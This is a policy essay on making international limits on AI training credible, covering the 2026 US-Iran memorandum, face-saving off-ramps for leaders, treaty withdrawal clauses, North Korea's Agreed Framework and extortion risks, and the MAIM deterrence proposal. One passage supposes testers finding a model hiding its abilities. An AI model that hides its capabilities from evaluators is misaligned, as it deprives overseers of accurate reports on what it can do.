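The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 to end their war had several weaknesses visible from the start. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the US Treasury quickly licensed Iranian oil sales until August 21. *Analysis-Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick* (Shalal and Gardner, 2026) reports that this reprieve was worth billions of dollars. Iran's nuclear steps were much vaguer. The two sides agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under supervision, but left the details and the future of enrichment to a final deal they were supposed to negotiate within 60 days.

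After the first talks, the American vice president reported good progress on nuclear matters, while Iran's spokesman said the talks had not covered details. The head of the IAEA said inspections would take place and that dates would be settled "very soon", but an Iranian official said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites. Israel's prime minister said the memorandum did not bind his country.

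Fighting resumed within about two weeks of the announcement. The United States later revoked the oil licence after accusing Iran of attacking ships, as Raufoglu reported in *US Strikes Iran, Revokes Oil License As Cease-Fire Wobbles*. On August 17 Iran's foreign ministry said the 60-day window was "no longer relevant" and blamed American violations, according to Argus Media's *Iran says 60-day MOU window ‘no longer relevant’* (2026). A more careful schedule might also have failed once the parties were at war. But this one granted a large benefit at the start and set no dated nuclear check for earning the next, so neither side had a small step it could withhold when the other disappointed it.

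In an AI schedule, one early warning would be a state that meets every easy deadline and asks for more time at the first hard one. Another would be a coalition that certifies a stage on time but doesn't deliver the chips. Inspectors and escrow officials could update the table of losses every month, and if either side's losses rose suddenly, the parties would have reason to divide the next step further. If the parties need to pause, the best time is at the end of a stage, when the state has received the relief it earned and nobody has started the next step.

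## Giving leaders a way to back down and a way out

A schedule that divides a bargain fairly can still fail because a leader cannot risk looking defeated. A government that stops a training run after a threat has to explain to its citizens, its army and its ruling party why it gave way. It may also want assurance that it can leave the agreement later if the terms prove bad for it. An off-ramp, which lets a government comply without appearing to surrender, can help with the first problem, and a withdrawal clause can help with the second.

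### What backing down costs a leader

Political scientists call the political damage from going back on a public commitment an audience cost. It is part of S in the compliance condition, and it can be larger than the value of what the leader concedes. Suppose a leader values a training run at 20 but expects to lose 45 by looking weak, so S is 65. If H is 100, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the left-hand side of the condition is 60, which is less than S, so the leader defies the threat. If a better explanation for backing down reduced the political damage to 25, S would fall to 45 and the leader would comply, even though the coalition had changed neither its threat nor its assurance.

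The coercer can also add to this political damage. A public ultimatum might raise p to 0.9, which adds 10 to the left-hand side, but if it also added 20 to the damage, it would make compliance less likely. The survey experiments in *Coercion and Provocation* found strong evidence that threats can harden a target's resolve. They found only suggestive evidence that the reasons were honour, vengeance and reputation.

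### How citizens judge different explanations

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) reported a 2015 survey experiment in which Chinese citizens judged a leader who made concessions in an imaginary conflict with Japan. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the harm that conflict would do to China's development, or accepted UN mediation. Approval fell below it when the leader backed down in response to American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

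Threats do not always have this effect. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) tested ways one state can make it easier for its opponent to concede. Counterthreats, reassurance and appeals to international norms could all reduce public disapproval of backing down. Perhaps a threat both insults citizens and shows them that standing firm would be dangerous, and which effect is stronger varies by case. Reassurance is the safer choice for a coalition because it can also lower q.

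Nguyen Cao (2025), in *To war or not to war*, asked 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021 about a harder, hypothetical case in which China occupies one of the Senkaku Islands and the Japanese government takes a tough stance and then backs down. In the group that read no explanation, 21 percent approved of the government's response. Five other groups each read one explanation.

| Explanation for backing down | Change in approval, in percentage points | Average rating, from −2 to 2 |
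|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.52 |
| Japan will take China to an international court | +21 | 0.08 |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | +17 | −0.07 |
| China threatens war | +15 | −0.17 |
| Japan will ask the UN to mediate | +14 | −0.14 |
| China threatens economic sanctions | +1 (not statistically significant) | −0.45 |

Even the most popular explanation left the average rating barely above neutral. In the court case, the government was also taking action over the island, and respondents may have been approving of that as well as the explanation. Because nobody read about a government that stood firm, the experiment shows how much an explanation helps, but not how much backing down lowers the rating.

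An earlier Japanese experiment by Shoko Kohama, Kai Quek and Atsushi Tago used a milder dispute in which Japan lost no territory. Nguyen Cao reports that about 45 percent of respondents approved of backing down without an explanation, and about 60 percent approved when the UN mediated. Mediation helped by a similar amount in both experiments, but the leader who had not lost anything started with far more support. This suggests offering leaders a way out early, before a dispute over a data centre becomes a national humiliation.

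Giving economic reasons for backing down helped in China but not in Japan. Nguyen Cao suggests that this was because the Japanese public remembered coping with Chinese limits on rare earth exports, or thought lost territory mattered more than money. A coalition should not assume that citizens will forgive a leader who gave in to save the country's chip supply.

American presidents can also limit the damage from backing down by explaining why they did it. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more forgiving of a president who backed down from a threat if he said new information had changed his mind. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, both Donald Trump and Barack Obama lost less support when they said backing down was in America's interest.

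None of this necessarily protects a leader's reputation abroad. According to a summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Kohama, Quek and Tago found that the strategies that worked on the Japanese public generally did not reduce the damage to Japan's reputation among foreigners. If a government is defying the coalition to show other states that it is tough, a good speech at home will not help much. The speech would also face more opposition than it does in surveys, where respondents usually read one explanation and no rival politician calls it an excuse. An authoritarian leader may also have more to fear from colleagues than from citizens.

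### Ways to stop without appearing to surrender

The simplest way out is for both sides to make a concession at the same time, so that each leader can point to what the other gave. In an AI dispute, a coalition member could open one of its own data centres to inspectors on the day the target stopped its run. Equal treatment seems to matter to the Chinese public. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* describes a survey of 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents expected the United States to treat China as an equal trading partner, and were willing to make sacrifices in a new trade war rather than capitulate.

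However, steps that look equal may not be. If two countries each pause one project, the country that is ahead keeps its lead. Each public may also decide that its own leader gave more. Quek and Yeung (2026), in *Deescalating a Trade War*, distinguish between matching a concession and visibly giving less or more in return. Their experiments during the US-China trade war show that the form and order of these steps affect whether de-escalation is politically feasible at home.

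A leader may find it easier to grant a request from a neutral party than a demand from a rival. On October 25, 1962, U Thant asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the American blockade of Cuba for a short time, and Khrushchev agreed. The Kennedy administration had privately encouraged the request. The ships carrying missiles had already turned back, so U Thant mainly gave Khrushchev a respectable reason for a decision he had already made. In the US-China tariff dispute, each side feared that moving first would look like capitulation. *How to find a face-saving way out of the US-China trade war* (Kai He, 2025) similarly suggested that Malaysia might bring them together at a regional summit, or that Beijing might publicly invite the Americans to China.

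A third party's request fails when the target accepts the mediator without agreeing to the request. A training run could finish while the parties are still negotiating where to meet, so the mediator should ask for the run to stop before discussing anything else.

A safety finding is a particularly good reason for backing down on AI, because it is the kind of new information that made Americans more forgiving. If a government's own testers found that a model was hiding its abilities or helping with weapons research, the government could stop the training run on their advice and take credit for being responsible. But the finding has to be true, because engineers who knew that the model had passed its tests might tell a journalist, and the government would then look both weak and dishonest. Even after a true finding, developers may fix the problem and ask to resume, so the agreement should require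 the government to stay below the ceiling whatever its testers conclude later.

Private concessions avoid the audience, as the secret trade over the Jupiter missiles did. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) uses a model to show that a private threat can sometimes work as well as a public one, because the target can give way without humiliation. Publicity can also harden the other side. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* surveyed experts across the Indo-Pacific about an imaginary crisis. American experts were the most confident that China would back down while the governments handled the crisis privately. When the scenario added Chinese publicity, it pushed the experts more towards standing firm than towards compromise.

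A secret concession that leaks may hurt a leader more than an open one, because the leader has to explain the secrecy too. Secret enforcement also deters less, since other governments tempted to break the rules never learn that the coalition made someone stop. A workable compromise might be to keep the demand secret and let the government announce the result as its own decision.

The coalition can also set a deadline privately. In October 1962, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that Washington needed an answer by the next day, but insisted that this was a statement of fact and not an ultimatum. The Soviet leadership felt the time pressure without having to yield to a public demand. However, the target knows that the coalition can let a private deadline pass without embarrassment. Linking the deadline to a scheduled event, such as the next chip shipment, would make it more believable.

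Any of these offers could lower p if the target decides that a coalition so anxious to spare it embarrassment will not punish it. A government can also use an off-ramp to gain time. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator from 2003 to 2005, later told an Iranian audience that during talks with the Europeans, Iran was installing equipment at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan. He was defending himself against critics who thought he had conceded too much, so he may have exaggerated, but the danger is real. The coalition can be flexible about the reason a government gives for stopping, as long as it is strict about when the government stops and about letting inspectors in.

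### Stopping a project that a president has boasted about

Suppose a president has opened a national AI centre on television and promised a model to rival those of the United States and China. The centre's largest training run would exceed the ceiling, and the coalition has privately told the president to stop it.

The president could keep the centre open under the same name, with the same staff, and move its chips to permitted work such as medical software. The president could then truthfully say that the centre had a new task and had not closed. The president could also cite any serious problem the country's testers had found, and point out that American and Chinese developers were under the same ceiling and admitted the same inspectors. The coalition could replace some of the lost prestige by placing an international safety laboratory at the centre.

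Two tempting claims would cause trouble later. If the president called the stop a short pause, citizens would expect the run to resume, and the president would eventually have to disappoint them or break the agreement. If the president claimed instead that the model was already finished, inspectors would have to ask where it was.

Koo and Quek (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, tested ways for the Chinese government to present backing down in the trade war with the United States as a win. Some of them reduced public disapproval, but the United States could undo this benefit by using the same language about itself, even when it was the side backing down. Coalition leaders should therefore avoid declaring victory, crediting their sanctions or revealing the private deadline.

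That restraint can draw criticism at home. When the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, George H. W. Bush avoided celebrating for fear of provoking a backlash against Gorbachev, and domestic critics complained that he seemed unmoved. A president who has to persuade Congress to release chips will be under more pressure to say that the threats worked. It would be safer to talk about what the coalition gained, such as inspectors at another large data centre, than about what the other president gave up. The two governments could show each other their statements beforehand. They could not stop legislators from gloating, but they could avoid repeating what the legislators said.

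### Withdrawal clauses and North Korea's exit

Off-ramps make limits easier to accept, but a government also has to consider living under those limits for a long time. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, far longer than most governments stay in office.

Article X of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council and explain what the events were, but nobody else has to agree with the explanation.

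North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the IAEA demanded to inspect two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste. It suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors. The following month it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had used up the rest in 1993. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid. The Security Council imposed no penalty in 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

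An AI agreement could require a state that cancels its withdrawal notice to begin the full notice period again if it later decides to leave. This would prevent a state from reviving an old notice and leaving a day later. The agreement could also require members to meet as soon as a state gives notice. But a better clause might not have kept North Korea in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it had been working on weapons while it was still a member. North Korea was also the only member to announce its withdrawal in the treaty's first fifty years, so the right to leave did not cause a general exodus.

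### How much notice an AI agreement needs

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares exit clauses to insurance. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that an agreement will turn out badly for it, in which case it would lose 100 units if it had to stay but only 30 if it could leave. The right to leave reduces its expected loss from 20 to 6, which makes it more likely to join.

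But every other member has the same right. If each of five members has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all of them stay for five years is only 28 percent. Stricter terms that cut the yearly chance to 2 percent would raise that to 60 percent. Members that expect the agreement to collapse will keep their training teams ready, which weakens the limits even before anyone leaves.

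Existing treaties handle the trade-off in different ways.

| Agreement | Minimum notice | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No exit before the end of 1936, and a conference within a year of any notice |
| Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | The state must explain its reasons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The state must explain its reasons |
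| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Six months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year | No notice in the first three years |

In December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the naval treaty. Battleships took years to build, so its rivals had a reasonable chance to respond in that time. AI development moves much faster, and would probably speed up further if AI systems took over AI research.

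The notice period should at least cover the time the other members need to get ready. In the earlier example, governments took a month to agree on a response and three months to restart their own training. A state planning to leave could prepare secretly and start training on the day its notice ended. Three months' notice would therefore give it a one-month head start. A fourth month would remove that head start if the state stayed under the limits and the inspectors remained until the last day. Six months would leave some time for delays and for talks that might persuade it to stay.

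A year's notice would give the other members more time, but it could keep a state bound by its limits after it had discovered a rival's secret project. That state needs a faster remedy. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) already lets a party suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of every party. An AI agreement could let members suspend their own limits within days of inspectors confirming such a breach, and keep the six-month notice for a state that leaves for any other reason. Members would have to apply the quick procedure narrowly, because one false accusation could release all of them from their limits.

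What a departing state keeps may matter more than when it leaves. At the speed assumed in the previous section's schedule, the 96,000 chips released to the state could reach the training ceiling in about seven hours. No notice period can make up for that if the other states are not ready. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to demand their equipment back from a state that left the safeguards system. Chip exporters could do the same, or keep the chips in a third country and end remote access on the day of withdrawal. Under such terms a state would lose more by leaving, so some states would ask for a larger reward before joining.

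The coalition also has to say what would happen to a state that left lawfully. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to suppress dangerous AI development by states outside the agreement too, if necessary. A state that left would therefore still risk sanctions or sabotage if it trained a large model. A government that discovered this only after joining would have good reason to think the coalition had misled it, so the withdrawal clause should list the penalties that would still apply.

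## Whether rewarding restraint invites extortion

A state that can lawfully leave an agreement can demand more money to stay, and a state outside it can start a forbidden training run and demand money to stop. Critics of rewards expect this to happen often. They argue that paying a state to stop encourages it to start again and encourages other governments to do the same. Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, made this complaint in May 2009, a few days after North Korea's second nuclear test, when he said, "I'm tired of buying the same horse twice." Critics also object that states that respected the limits all along would get nothing, while the one that broke them would get chips or cash.

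The argument that rewarding restraint invites extortion is much older than nuclear weapons. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) quotes Machiavelli's warning that people to whom a ruler openly yields "will seek to extort further concessions".

### When staging a provocation pays

Consider a government that has no wish for a frontier model but owns a large data centre. It could use the centre for a forbidden training run and then offer to stop for a price. Let K be the cost of the provocation, R the value of the reward and r the chance of receiving it. Staging the run pays if:

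rR > K

Using the data centre this way for three months might cost the government $100 million in electricity and lost business. The coalition has just given another country $1 billion worth of chips to end a similar run. If the government thinks it has a 20 percent chance of getting the same deal, its expected reward is $200 million, so it starts a run it would not otherwise have considered.

K is probably lower for AI than for nuclear weapons. A plutonium plant takes years to build and has few other uses, but a data centre can be returned to ordinary computing the day after the coalition pays.

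Believable assurances make the extortion problem worse. A government that stages a run to be rewarded for stopping it plans to comply, so it cares about q, the chance of being punished after it complies. If the coalition's assurances are believable, q is close to zero and staging a run carries almost no risk.

Even so, paying once may look sensible to the coalition. If the run threatens it with $4 billion in expected harm, a $1 billion payment saves $3 billion. But the final saving depends on how many further provocations the payment causes. If each payment prompts half a new provocation on average, the coalition will eventually spend $2 billion, which still saves $2 billion. If each prompts three quarters of one, the total reaches $4 billion and the saving disappears. If each prompts one or more, the total grows without limit.

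### Why conceding can be rational

Economists have studied the case for refusing with a model of a chain store that faces possible competitors in many towns. The store may start a costly price war in the first town to deter competitors in the others. Two 1982 papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this can be rational if competitors are unsure whether the store would prefer to fight.

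Treisman adds that fighting uses up resources. In his model, a defender faces two challengers in turn. Say each dispute is worth 15 units, and a fight uses up 10 units of each side's resources. Only a strong defender can win a fight, and the challengers think there is a 70 percent chance that this defender is strong.

A strong defender that fights the first challenger wins 15 and loses 10 in the fight. If the fight halves its strength, it could win only 7.5 from the second challenger, less than the 10 it would lose by fighting again. The second challenger sees this and makes its demand, so the defender ends up with 5. If the defender concedes the first dispute, it keeps its strength. The second challenger then faces a 70 percent chance of losing 25, an expected loss of 17.5, and prefers to give up the 15. Conceding therefore leaves the defender with 15 instead of 5. It also doesn't reveal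 weakness, because a strong defender would have done the same.

Treisman illustrates this with Britain, which conceded a series of disputes to the United States around 1900. Britain gave way over Venezuela's border in 1896, but France did not take this as a sign of weakness, and it backed down when the two countries confronted each other in Sudan two years later. Spain under Philip IV fought repeatedly to protect its reputation, but by 1640 it could not deter revolts in Catalonia and Portugal. Treisman says these cases show the model's relevance but do not test the model.

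A coalition enforcing AI limits would also have limited resources, since each round of chip controls would cost exporters sales and use up some of its members' patience. But Treisman's model excludes the possibilities that most worry critics. It fixes the number of challengers, so a concession cannot create new ones. It also assumes the defender knows how much each challenger would lose by fighting, so none can gain by pretending to be more dangerous than it is. Treisman recommends demanding less from challengers that have less to lose by fighting. If the defender could not identify them, every challenger would have a reason to pretend it had little to lose.

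He also argues that conceding to a nuclear-armed North Korea would not show that the United States lacked the resolve to fight states without nuclear weapons. That distinction would protect America's reputation, but other governments might conclude that they should get nuclear weapons.

The state that the coalition wants to stop also has a reputation to protect. Sechser argues that weak states resist because giving in would invite further demands, and that a payment can compensate them for that risk. But a payment generous enough to reassure the target makes the coalition look easier to exploit.

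Pauly (2025) writes in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that scholars generally find that rewards make diplomacy more likely to succeed, despite the risk of exploitation. He adds that an offer can itself be reassuring, because it suggests that the coercer wants a deal. In August 2013, for example, an American offer to let Iran keep some uranium enrichment helped speed up secret talks. This is a good reason to offer rewards in a particular dispute, but it provides little evidence about what other states learn from them.

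### Bargaining with a half-built programme

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) examines how South Korea, Japan and North Korea used unfinished nuclear programmes to demand concessions. A state that does this faces its own version of the assurance dilemma, because it has to convince others that it will build a bomb if they refuse and that it will stop if they agree. Each step towards a bomb makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. Volpe finds a "sweet spot" where both are believable, which begins when a state first becomes able to produce the material for a bomb.

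The invented figures below show why the middle is the best place to bargain. In them, the state's arsenal would cost the payer 100, so the payer should offer at most 100 times the amount by which payment reduces the chance of an arsenal.

| Stage of the programme | Chance of an arsenal without payment | Chance of an arsenal after payment | Most the payer should offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 10% | 5% | 5 |
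| First bomb material | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Tested weapon | 95% | 80% | 15 |

For AI, the middle stage would probably begin when a state has assembled enough chips and started a large training run. It would end when the model is finished, because the state could then hide a copy and nobody could be sure it had given the model up. A nuclear programme can stay in this stage for years, but a training run may pass through it in weeks. The coalition would then have very little time to find out whether the state was bluffing, even though the pressure to pay would be greatest during this stage.

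### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea started a small reactor at Yongbyon in 1986. *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence, 2020) estimates that it could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and that two larger reactors under construction would have raised the total to about thirty. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the small reactor's fuel, from which it could extract plutonium, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped reopen negotiations.

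The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva that October. Its text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), required North Korea to freeze its reactors within a month and let inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States would arrange for a group of countries to build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to producing bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and would supply heavy oil until the first one was working. North Korea could leave its hardest concessions until late. It would account fully for its past plutonium production only when much of the reactor project was complete, and would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were ready.

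Bill Clinton backed the deal with a personal letter to Kim Jong Il, *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework* (Clinton, 1994), in which he promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and oil. If the project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would try to provide them from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Less than three weeks later, Republicans won control of both houses, and many of them opposed the deal.

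The oil schedule in the table comes from the Congressional Research Service (2002).

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze of the plutonium reactors | November 1994 | Began on time and lasted until December 2002 |
| Heavy oil | 50,000 tons in 1995, then 500,000 tons a year | Arrived, often late, until November 2002 |
| Fewer barriers to trade | January 1995 | A few changes on time, but most waited until June 2000 |
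| Two light-water reactors | 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the project ended in 2006 |
| Full account of past plutonium production | Before key reactor parts arrived | Never happened |

In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials with intelligence that they were secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The Americans said the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors the next month.

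### Extortion rewarded or promises not kept

Those who see the deal as extortion can point to North Korea's secret enrichment. North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network while receiving oil. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to implementing a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned it. In *The Unraveling of North Korea's Proliferation Blackmail Strategy*, Volpe (2017) argues that the deal protected Yongbyon from attack while North Korea developed missiles and enrichment elsewhere. He also thinks Kim's government came to depend on extorting foreign aid to keep the elite loyal.

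The other reading is that the United States did not deliver what it had promised. The reactor contract was due within six months, but the parties signed it only in December 1995, and work on the site did not begin until 1997. North Korea could reasonably conclude that r, the chance of receiving the reactors, was falling. It still kept its own plutonium reactors frozen for eight years, and the two larger ones decayed until they were useless.

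Lawrence also argues that North Korea's choice of reward doesn't fit the extortion reading, because a blackmailer should want its reward quickly and with few conditions. Coal or oil power stations would have been cheaper, faster to build and easier to connect to North Korea's grid. Yet North Korea insisted on light-water reactors, which it could not run without foreign fuel and expertise. Lawrence thinks North Korea wanted to tie the United States into a long relationship. Construction accounts for around 70 percent of the cost of nuclear power, so whoever paid for the reactors would have a large investment to protect. He argues that American politicians undermined this commitment by treating the reactors as a bribe, which made them hard to fund.

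His argument explains the choice of reactors well, but not the secret enrichment. North Korea may also have wanted reactors for prestige, or because they were worth more. The enrichment seems to have begun after the delays were obvious but years before the United States stopped supplying oil, so its timing doesn't show whether North Korea was insuring itself against an American breach or had always planned to cheat.

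Whatever North Korea intended, the deal secured considerable restraint. If the country had finished its larger reactors by 1998 and run them at full output for four years, they would have produced enough material for about 120 bombs. North Korea might not have managed that during a famine, but even a fraction of that material would have been enough for a far larger arsenal than the one or two bombs American intelligence thought it might have in 2002.

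### The later bargains

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, during negotiations with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea known as the Six-Party Talks. In February 2007 the other countries agreed to provide a million tons of heavy oil, or aid of equal value, if North Korea shut and disabled its nuclear site at Yongbyon and declared its nuclear programmes. North Korea closed the site that July and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the following June. The others had delivered roughly three quarters of the aid when the talks broke down in December 2008 over how to verify the declaration. Gates did not want to pay for the shutdown again, since the United States had already paid for a freeze at the same reactor in 1994.

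On February 29, 2012, North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States agreed to provide 240,000 tons of food aid. About two weeks later, North Korea announced plans to launch a satellite on a rocket that used similar technology to a long-range missile. The launch went ahead in April, and the United States withheld the food.

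Volpe thinks North Korea had the most bargaining power in the early 1990s, when it was just starting to produce plutonium and could promise to stop without giving up much. Once it had tested a bomb, ending the programme would have been a much greater sacrifice, so others had less reason to believe an offer to end it.

North Korea's record partly supports the extortion argument, because it promised the same restraint in return for rewards more than once, and each crisis brought an offer. But the offers shrank from two reactors to oil and then to food that never arrived, while the arsenal grew. North Korea continued its nuclear tests in 2013, 2016 and 2017, after the rewards had stopped. Volpe himself thinks the Kim government had long wanted nuclear weapons to make up for its weaker conventional forces, and may have discovered their value for blackmail by accident. Rewards probably helped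 North Korea profit from a programme it would have pursued anyway.

### Whether other states copied North Korea

States were bargaining this way long before 1994. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) describes a 1975 assessment in which the CIA observed that several American allies had used the possibility of going nuclear to demand concessions. Australia, Italy, South Korea and West Germany sought military help or firmer defence commitments, and Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa. The CIA predicted that such cases would become more common. Volpe considers this prescient because Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia later made similar threats.

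This list shows that the tactic spread, but not that rewarding one state caused another to try it. A government with a nuclear programme could think of the idea itself. Iran began bargaining after others exposed its secret facilities in 2002, and a former spokesman for its negotiators described the approach as "turning threats into opportunities". Saudi Arabia's behaviour was closer to imitation. In 2015, while Iran was negotiating to keep some enrichment, the Saudis threatened to match it while seeking a defence treaty and weapons from Washington.

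Volpe also writes that countries do not start expensive nuclear projects just to trade them away. They usually want the technology for other reasons and discover its bargaining value later. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) reports that bargaining with nuclear technology worked for some states but failed for many others.

*Delaying Doomsday* (2020), by Rupal Mehta, is the main comparative work on rewards, and it uses statistics and case studies to examine why states abandon nuclear programmes. Mehta argues that a combination of rewards and penalties, backed by the threat of force, is the most persuasive. That supports offering rewards to states that already have programmes, but the book does not measure how many other states start programmes to earn them. A coalition therefore cannot use the nuclear record to estimate whether each payment would prompt an average of 0.1 new provocations or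 0.75.

Carbon markets provide clearer evidence that payments can increase what they are meant to eliminate. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some chemical plants earned credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced as waste. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that Russian plants raised their output of waste gases to unprecedented levels once producing more earned them more credits. Companies have less to fear from sanctions than governments do, but a data centre is closer to a chemical plant than to a bomb programme in that its owner can increase the forbidden activity quickly and cheaply.

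### Safeguards and their limits

The most direct safeguard is to pay for continued compliance instead of for stopping. The coalition could give every compliant member $20 million a year and suspend the payments for two years after a forbidden run. A member that started a run would lose $40 million and earn nothing from it. With 100 members, however, this would cost $2 billion a year, twice the single payment in the earlier example. Most of the money would go to states that had never planned a large run.

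An equal payment would also be far too small for a state with a serious programme. A common formula can instead cover each member's verified costs, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does. But this gives states a reason to build something expensive so that they can be paid to close it, so the formula needs to count only projects and chips that existed before a baseline date. That date should fall before negotiations begin, since states may start building as soon as they expect to be paid.

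A baseline leaves the coalition with nothing to offer a state that starts a dangerous project later. If a payment would end the danger cheaply, members will be tempted to make an exception, and a state that foresees this has a reason to start such a project. Requiring every member to approve any payment outside the formula would make the coalition's refusal to pay more believable, but it could also block a payment worth making.

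Spreading payments over time limits what an extortionist can collect. When the 2012 deal with North Korea collapsed, the United States lost almost nothing because it had not yet shipped the food. Under the Agreed Framework, annual oil deliveries compensated North Korea for each year of the freeze as it happened. But a state that receives a payment every year can threaten to restart its program every year, and it may reasonably ask for more as its scientists find cheaper ways to train models. A fixed schedule of payments for five or ten years would give it fewer chances to renegotiate.

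The coalition also needs to deter states from starting a forbidden run that they plan to stop for a reward. It could announce in advance that any state starting such a run will lose $150 million from its deposit or future benefits, even if it later stops. In the earlier example, this would raise K from $100 million to $250 million, which is more than the expected reward of $200 million. The state would still have the same incentive to stop, because it would lose the $150 million either way and the larger penalties would still depend on whether it complied. But a state might regard the charge as a broken assurance unless the agreement spelled it out, and inspectors would have to distinguish deliberate runs from accidental ones.

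Finally, the coalition could refuse to discuss money until the run has stopped and inspectors have secured any partly trained model. This would prevent the state from using an approaching deadline as leverage. It would not work against a government that cared more about finishing the model than about being paid.

### When the ability to make promises invites demands

Promises can attract demands just as payments do. Patell and Guest worry that a state able to bind itself may face demands to bind itself further. But they answer the complaint that reassuring a rival is an undue concession by arguing that the United States would do it for its own benefit, to reduce the risk of war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war with the Soviet Union.

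A president who cannot bind a successor can honestly give that as a reason for refusing a rival's request for a lasting promise. Chips held in escrow, or hardware that enforces limits automatically, would remove that excuse. If the United States used escrow to back a promise not to attack, a rival might threaten to leave the agreement unless the United States also used it to back a promise about Taiwan or trade.

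The United States could still refuse, and a rival would need a believable threat to pressure it into agreeing. The parties could also agree that escrow would cover only promises about AI, and that anyone asking for a new commitment must accept the same one. These terms would protect a small state less well. A coalition that could already switch off the small state's chips remotely might keep asking for new controls, and an equal limit on both sides would hurt the small state more if it had only one data centre.

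## Testing current AI proposals for credible assurance

A state deciding whether to trust a coalition will start by reading what the coalition has put in writing. A negotiator can find the weak points in any proposal before that state does by turning the compliance condition into six questions and checking the proposal against each one.

1. Is the demand limited? A target that expects a new demand as soon as it meets the current one has little reason to meet it.
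2. Who could punish a state that complies? Every government or legislature that can act alone adds to q, the chance of punishment after compliance.
3. What would the coercer lose by breaking its promise?
4. What reward would arrive, and when?
5. What happens after a minor breach? If the full penalty follows, the state may as well commit a major one.
6. How would a leader explain compliance at home? Any humiliation is part of S, the cost of complying.

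One weak answer need not ruin a proposal, since a large reward can make up for a fairly high q.

### Counting threats and assurances

Pauly counted thirteen threats for every assurance in American strategy documents. A reader can begin assessing a draft treaty with a similar count, marking each sentence that threatens consequences for a state that violates the treaty and each sentence that assures a state it will not be harmed if it complies. Promised benefits need a separate count, because a reward does not assure a state that it will be safe.

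The ratio is only a rough guide. A text may imply assurances that it does not state, and one precise clause can reassure as much as a dozen vague ones. The American documents are also written for allies and voters, who may want to hear threats. A lopsided ratio is a reason to examine the assurances more closely, but it does not prove that a target would disbelieve them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

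*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a rival dominance. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while this sabotage would come before the rival succeeded. Responses could range from spying and covert interference to open attacks on data centres and, in extreme cases, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the United States and China are already close to this situation, and they propose ways to make it more stable.

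The demand is narrower than a ban on large training runs. A state could keep improving its AI and selling AI services as long as it did not bid for dominance, so S would be fairly small for most governments. The state would also have to accept some inspection and avoid fortifying its data centres.

In the chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues warn repeatedly that rivals will disable a threatening project, but only one short passage comes close to an assurance. It recommends distinguishing destabilising projects from acceptable uses, so that states are less likely to attack data centres that merely run consumer services. Greater openness would bring that benefit, but no state promises not to attack. Elsewhere, they write that a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so a compliant state could still be attacked if a single rival judged it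 too dangerous.

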